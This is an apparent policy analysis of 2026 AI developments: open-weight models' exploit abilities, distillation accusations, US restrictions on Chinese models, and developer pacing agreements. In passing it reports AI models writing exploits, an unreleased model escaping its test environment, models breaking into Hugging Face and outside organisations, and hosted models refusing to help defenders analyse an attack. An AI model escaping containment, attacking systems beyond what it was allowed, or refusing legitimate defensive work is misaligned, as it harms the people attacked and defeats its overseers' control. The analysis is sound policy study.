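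The American models also ran without their usual safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a much better model that refuses him. For that person, the lag is shorter than the lag estimated from test scores.

Later evidence is more worrying. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so this task is not directly comparable with Kimi K3's failures on V8. But it does mean that defenders who use a strong closed model to find and fix flaws may also give useful information to attackers with a weaker open one.

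### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

Even if every leading developer kept its weights closed, each year more companies could afford to build a model of a given ability, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If the computing power it needs falls threefold a year, training a model of the same ability will cost about $3.7 million after three years. If it falls sixfold a year, the cost will be about $0.5 million, which is within reach of a small company.

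The real rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by researchers mostly from Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). At eight months, the $100 million run would cost $4.4 million after three years. At five months it would cost about $0.7 million, and at 14 months about $17 million. Even the sixfold rate is a little faster than the fastest rate in that interval. The paper's data mostly predate models that reason at length before answering, so today's rate may be different.

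Lower training costs don't necessarily close the gap between leaders and followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, points out that the leaders can use the same improvements. Suppose one company spends $100 million on training and another spends $10 million. If training becomes three times as efficient, they can build what would previously have cost $300 million and $30 million. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to discover dangerous abilities first, which gives them time to prepare before others catch up.

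A lead over open-weight models helps where a better model can protect people from a worse one. For example, a software company can use this year's best model to look for flaws that attackers will be able to find with next year's open-weight models. The lead is less reassuring where a fixed level of ability is enough to do serious harm, however far ahead the leaders are.

Epoch AI's data suggest that some followers have caught up faster than these efficiency gains alone would allow. Its index puts OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from the following January, at 148. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing power to train. If efficiency triples each year, an elevenfold reduction should take more than two years, but Moonshot achieved it in less than six months. Epoch labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI may have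 used more computing power than a score of 150 required. Kimi K2.5 may also be weaker than its benchmark scores suggest. But Moonshot may have saved money by learning from its competitors' models too.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. For tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude.

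### Distillation and the American accusations

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a developer benefit from a rival's spending without the rival's weights. AI companies routinely use the technique to make small versions of their own models, but American companies forbid customers to use it to copy a leading model.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of taking American companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". On 22 July his office singled out Moonshot. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's summary of the charge, the company may have run a covert platform for distilling American models and trained its own models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain.

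The fullest accusation came in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. They judged that the Chinese government probably knew. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* lists distillation alongside rented chips among Washington's current concerns about Chinese AI.

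There is good reason to believe that some distillation happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, yet they began sharing information to detect it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. It is less clear how much the Chinese models benefited. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small number of well-chosen answers can make a large difference late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason. Measuring that difference would require training the same model without those answers.

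The accusations also affect estimates of what it costs to catch up. DeepSeek said training V3 cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies object that the figure also omits the true cost of data from distillation. If they are right, a developer without access to a stronger model would have to spend more than DeepSeek did, and a government could lengthen the lag by stopping distillation.

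Copying is difficult to stop because a question from a Chinese laboratory can look just like one from any other customer. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also suggest giving suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or quietly switching them to a weaker model. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing why.

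Restricting dangerous functions in public models may also delay their appearance in open-weight models, because a public model that refuses to write exploits gives copiers no exploits to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits, but this is only a hypothesis.

### American companies that use Chinese models

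American companies were adopting Chinese models while officials were accusing their developers of copying. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the website Hugging Face. This shows how much developers experiment with Qwen, but many of those models may have few or no users.

Data from OpenRouter, an American service that directs requests to different AI models, are more informative about use. According to a congressional report that Uren (2026) describes, 60% of the American token requests OpenRouter handled in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are hardly typical, since people use such a service partly to compare models. The data also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers and those that buy directly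 from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Open-weight models' share of tokens also differs from their share of revenue. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the report. If the gap were always that large, the open-weight models' 60% of tokens would account for less than 5% of revenue.

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China, began investigating in April and published the report on 20 November. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash uses several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5. The companies told the committees they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

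Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, summarised the 12 recommendations. They include:

- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in work under federal contracts;
- their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- a standard list of the models inside each AI product, so that buyers can tell where they came from;
- a national programme to develop American open-weight models.

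The investigation did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive data because of a Chinese model. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks and thinks the greater danger is that Chinese models win the market because they are good enough and far cheaper. Congress has not enacted the recommendations. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairs in January.

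The Trump administration has considered milder measures. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials discussed making companies such as Airbnb say on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials wanted to discourage use of the models without a ban that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear how much support the idea had, and the government had not yet punished any Chinese AI company.

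Officials have also discussed banning particular models, which the White House preferred to banning all Chinese open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which cites the New York Times. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, describes other options, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories and an executive order that would make American hosts of their models meet security requirements and accept liability.

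A general ban might not survive in court. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that it could conflict with the First Amendment, according to Outlook India, an argument also made in the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. Procurement rules are safer because a government can choose what it buys. An order made public in October already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies.

Pressure without a ban may be enough to change some companies' behaviour. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint reports. But SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had bought Anysphere in August and had a commercial reason to replace the Chinese model Kimi anyway.

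### What rules on use can achieve

These proposals mix two aims that need different tools. One is to keep American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers. Procurement rules, disclosure and liability for hosts could all help, since most companies want to obey the law and keep their government contracts. The other is to stop criminals and hostile states from using the models in attacks. An American ban would do very little to prevent this, because attackers abroad can download the same files.

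Companies that host open-weight models have some control over attackers while the models are large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, or the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. Few people own such a machine, so most would have to rent one or use somebody else's copy of the model. A host can keep records and refuse customers, much as developers of closed models do. But OpenAI's Dean Ball, quoted in The Decoder, warned that too much legal risk for the large cloud companies would push start-ups to "sketchier providers".

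Regulating hosts also becomes less effective over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the best models by a year or less. If that continues, someone who needs a rented server to run a model this year will be able to run an equally capable one on a home computer next year, with no host to regulate.

The two aims also conflict in the plan for American open-weight models. The plan would give companies an alternative to Qwen and Kimi, and the report proposes lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren calls this a possible "framework for domestic distillation" and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it. If the programme succeeded, American companies would depend less on China, but attackers would have another strong model to download.

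### Competition and defence

Many American companies oppose restrictions. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that is also against a ban, quotes two letters from July 2026. In the first, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that losing access to foreign models would raise start-ups' costs and entrench the largest firms. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others argued that open weights strengthen competition and may be one of the most important ways to make AI safe.

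The signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft sells access to open-weight ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed an open letter against regulating open weights. But The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese models, which undercut their prices. These motives do not make the competition argument wrong, because a company with no alternative to two or three closed developers would have to accept their prices and could suddenly lose a service.

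The best recent evidence that openness helps defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but they blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

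The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defenses. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

Hugging Face has unusually skilled staff who could set up a large model during an emergency, which most hospitals could not do. It used an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help, not because it needed to own the weights. Closed developers could meet much of the need for models that will help defenders by approving organisations in advance for less restricted versions, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do for selected organisations. A small company without approval before an attack would still have to rely on whatever model it can download.

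## Agreements to hold back: AI developers and governments in 2026

A developer that keeps its model weights private cannot stop a rival from publishing similar ones. Until 2026, restraint depended mostly on promises that each company made alone. That year, several developers began to discuss slowing down together. An agreement to do so would be an unusual cartel, because its members would limit what they build as well as what they sell.

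### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known of these promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

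GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, sets out Anthropic's main argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger a costly pause.

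Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. First, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Second, some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

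Critics objected that people had understood the old pledge as unconditional, and that a promise that depends on competitors is very different. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not adopt similar rules, but readers could easily have missed that.

A supplier that holds back only while others do gives them a reason to keep holding back, so conditional restraint is not a weakness in itself. But Anthropic's condition concerns its lead, not its rivals' conduct. If two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither has to pause. The leaders were close to level in November, when the AI blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one broad index and trailed it by three points on another.

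Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. Outsiders would therefore learn of a breach largely from Anthropic itself, and the penalty would be embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some staff or customers.

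### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which did not commit their employers to anything. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not yet asking for one. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow development alone.

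Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He was worried by the attack on Hugging Face and by recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
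- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. It promised to let evaluators publish without its editorial control, and to remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others watch Anthropic but does not slow it down. Even so, rivals can't rely on a common limit until they have some way to see a breach.

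Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had already told his staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. This was a different restraint from the one Amodei wanted, which was to limit development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, according to ETV Bharat, and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

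The promise about evaluators soon proved difficult to keep. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies let evaluators in but did not give them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Another concern is who pays the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Banks also pay for their own audits, but a firm with that much income at stake may hesitate to publish a damaging report.

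### Pauses without a bargain

In August, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links this to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. In September, after more incidents, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The two companies held back at about the same time, but each was responding to its own accidents.

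Rivals kept releasing models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause became public, although it restricted access at first. In November Anthropic, Google and OpenAI itself all had new models out. These releases are weak evidence that anyone exploited the pause, because companies usually finish training a model well before launch. But no competitor is known to have stopped training in response, and OpenAI had no way to find out whether any had. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether others kept comparable standards.

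Amodei announced a different kind of delay the same day. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and its February policy probably did not require it. This makes the delay the clearest case in 2026 of a leading developer slowing down by choice.

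The six-week delay could still put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, because it is longer than the one-month gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on the British network-attack test in spring. OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's, which called for shared limits but did not promise a matching delay.

### The White House accord

The widest agreement among American suppliers was also one of the least demanding. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on what he calls "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Five days after the signing, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a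 "Super Intelligence Force".

The accord included Meta and xAI, which had been less enthusiastic than Anthropic about slowing development and might not have joined a stricter agreement. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but that would do little to slow the industry unless those procedures limited what the company could train. The companies had not agreed on a common limit.

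### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The channel could help if, for example, an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. The agreement placed no limit on either country's developers. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year.

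The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement came with inspections, and the other side would have little evidence if a commander let a machine choose targets. Both also concern how armies use AI, so a developer could train any model without violating them.

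In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks. But the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* noted that the two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. They had also just argued over the American rule on rented chips, and Bessent said that restrictions on chip sales would stay. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

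### Antitrust law

American AI companies that agreed to slow down together might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output, in which case a safety justification would probably not save it.

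The law firm cites a similar Supreme Court case from 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected that argument. AI developers could say that the danger from AI is far greater, but they would still be asking judges to accept safety as a reason for limiting competition.

Judges would have reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown could be profitable. Unlike nuclear exporters that turn away a buyer, AI developers that all train fewer models save an enormous amount of money and can keep charging for their existing ones. This might make a pacing agreement easier to keep than most agreements to withhold a technology, but the agreement would also hurt customers and smaller competitors. The American Conservative objects that Amodei's plan would create a cartel of established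 companies, protected by rules that only they could afford to follow.

Each company can pause on its own without breaching antitrust law, but its competitors could then get ahead. Companies can also share safety research while setting their own timetables, and an existing statute partly protects joint research. Congress could exempt them from antitrust law, or it could impose the same limit on every company, which would require no agreement among competitors. Amodei prefers regulation because it would also bind companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The Nuclear Suppliers Group avoided the antitrust problem because its members were governments.

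### Measuring progress and finding a breach

To agree on a limit, developers need a common way to measure their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in November, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that assigns each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI proposes that a developer whose model passes an agreed threshold should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. For the first threshold, the developer would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

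Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of one in 2^100. If one splits it into 50 tokens and the other into 25, their perplexities are 2^(100/50), or 4, and 2^(100/25), or 16, even though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring per character would solve this, but the companies would still need a test passage that none of their models had been trained on.

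InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) lists further weaknesses, citing TechCrunch. Perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay under the limit while its products became much more capable. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

Amodei compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. It suggests a better precedent, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were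 harder to detect from a distance.

Governments could count chips instead of measuring progress, which would be easier to check. But a cap on chips would restrict ordinary services along with training, and it would allow stronger models each year as training became more efficient. To enforce a limit on training itself, inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing. American companies might let evaluators they had chosen do this, but the United States and China would have to admit each other's inspectors to buildings that hold commercial and possibly military secrets.

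### Suppliers who stay outside

An agreement among American companies would leave out the Chinese developers who publish their models' weights. Their models trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months, so a six-month freeze could use up most or all of the American lead. But the Chinese developers might slow down too if they had no newer American models to copy.

Amodei wants American developers to slow down while tighter chip controls and action against distillation protect their lead. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Beijing can read this plan as an attempt to hold China back. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The measures that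 reassure Washington about slowing down therefore make Beijing less likely to join the slowdown.

### When holding back is worth it

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Whether the comparison is right depends on how dangerous the developers think the race is. Suppose two developers compete for a prize. They split it if both race or both hold back, but if only one races, it takes the whole prize. Racing may also cause a catastrophe in which each loses 300. The numbers are invented, and the last four columns give one developer's expected result.

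| Chance of catastrophe if one races / both race | Prize | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 15% | 100 | 50 | 70 | −30 | 5 |
| 20% / 25% | 100 | 50 | 40 | −60 | −25 |
| 20% / 25% | 200 | 100 | 140 | −60 | 25 |

In the first row, a developer always does better by racing, so an agreement needs a penalty of more than 20 for a breach. In the second, a developer that is confident the other will hold back does best by holding back too, so good inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement. Doubling the prize makes racing tempting again, and the penalty then has to exceed 40.

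This is why the way leaders talk about AI matters. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins", he describes a very large prize. A paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in the New Indian Express, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. In that model, where the leader in the race would pause but the follower would use the pause to catch up, the follower stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could do more for an agreement than another export rule, but Beijing would have to believe evidence supplied by its main competitor.

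### One project, or several powers that can stop each other

One way to end the competition is to have a single supplier. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would run it jointly, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The consortium could then stop to fix a problem without a rival overtaking it.

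The main objection to a joint monopoly on AI development, as with any monopoly, is the power it would hold, and in this case nobody outside could build a rival to check it. Its members would also need to trust each other before it started. The United States and the Soviet Union lacked that trust when they discussed a nuclear monopoly in 1946. The members would still have to detect secret projects elsewhere.

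*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that such trust is missing. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival comes close to overwhelming superiority, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and eventually perhaps by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state has a reason not to seek such superiority. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also recommend that states keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and build up their own industries to avoid depending on a rival.

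This plan needs no treaty, and it leaves several powers in place to restrain each other. Its main weakness is that a state would have to strike before its rival succeeded, relying on what its spies could learn about a training run. A nuclear power, by contrast, retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Striking too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, but if the state waited until it was certain, the rival might already have copied the finished weights to other data centres.
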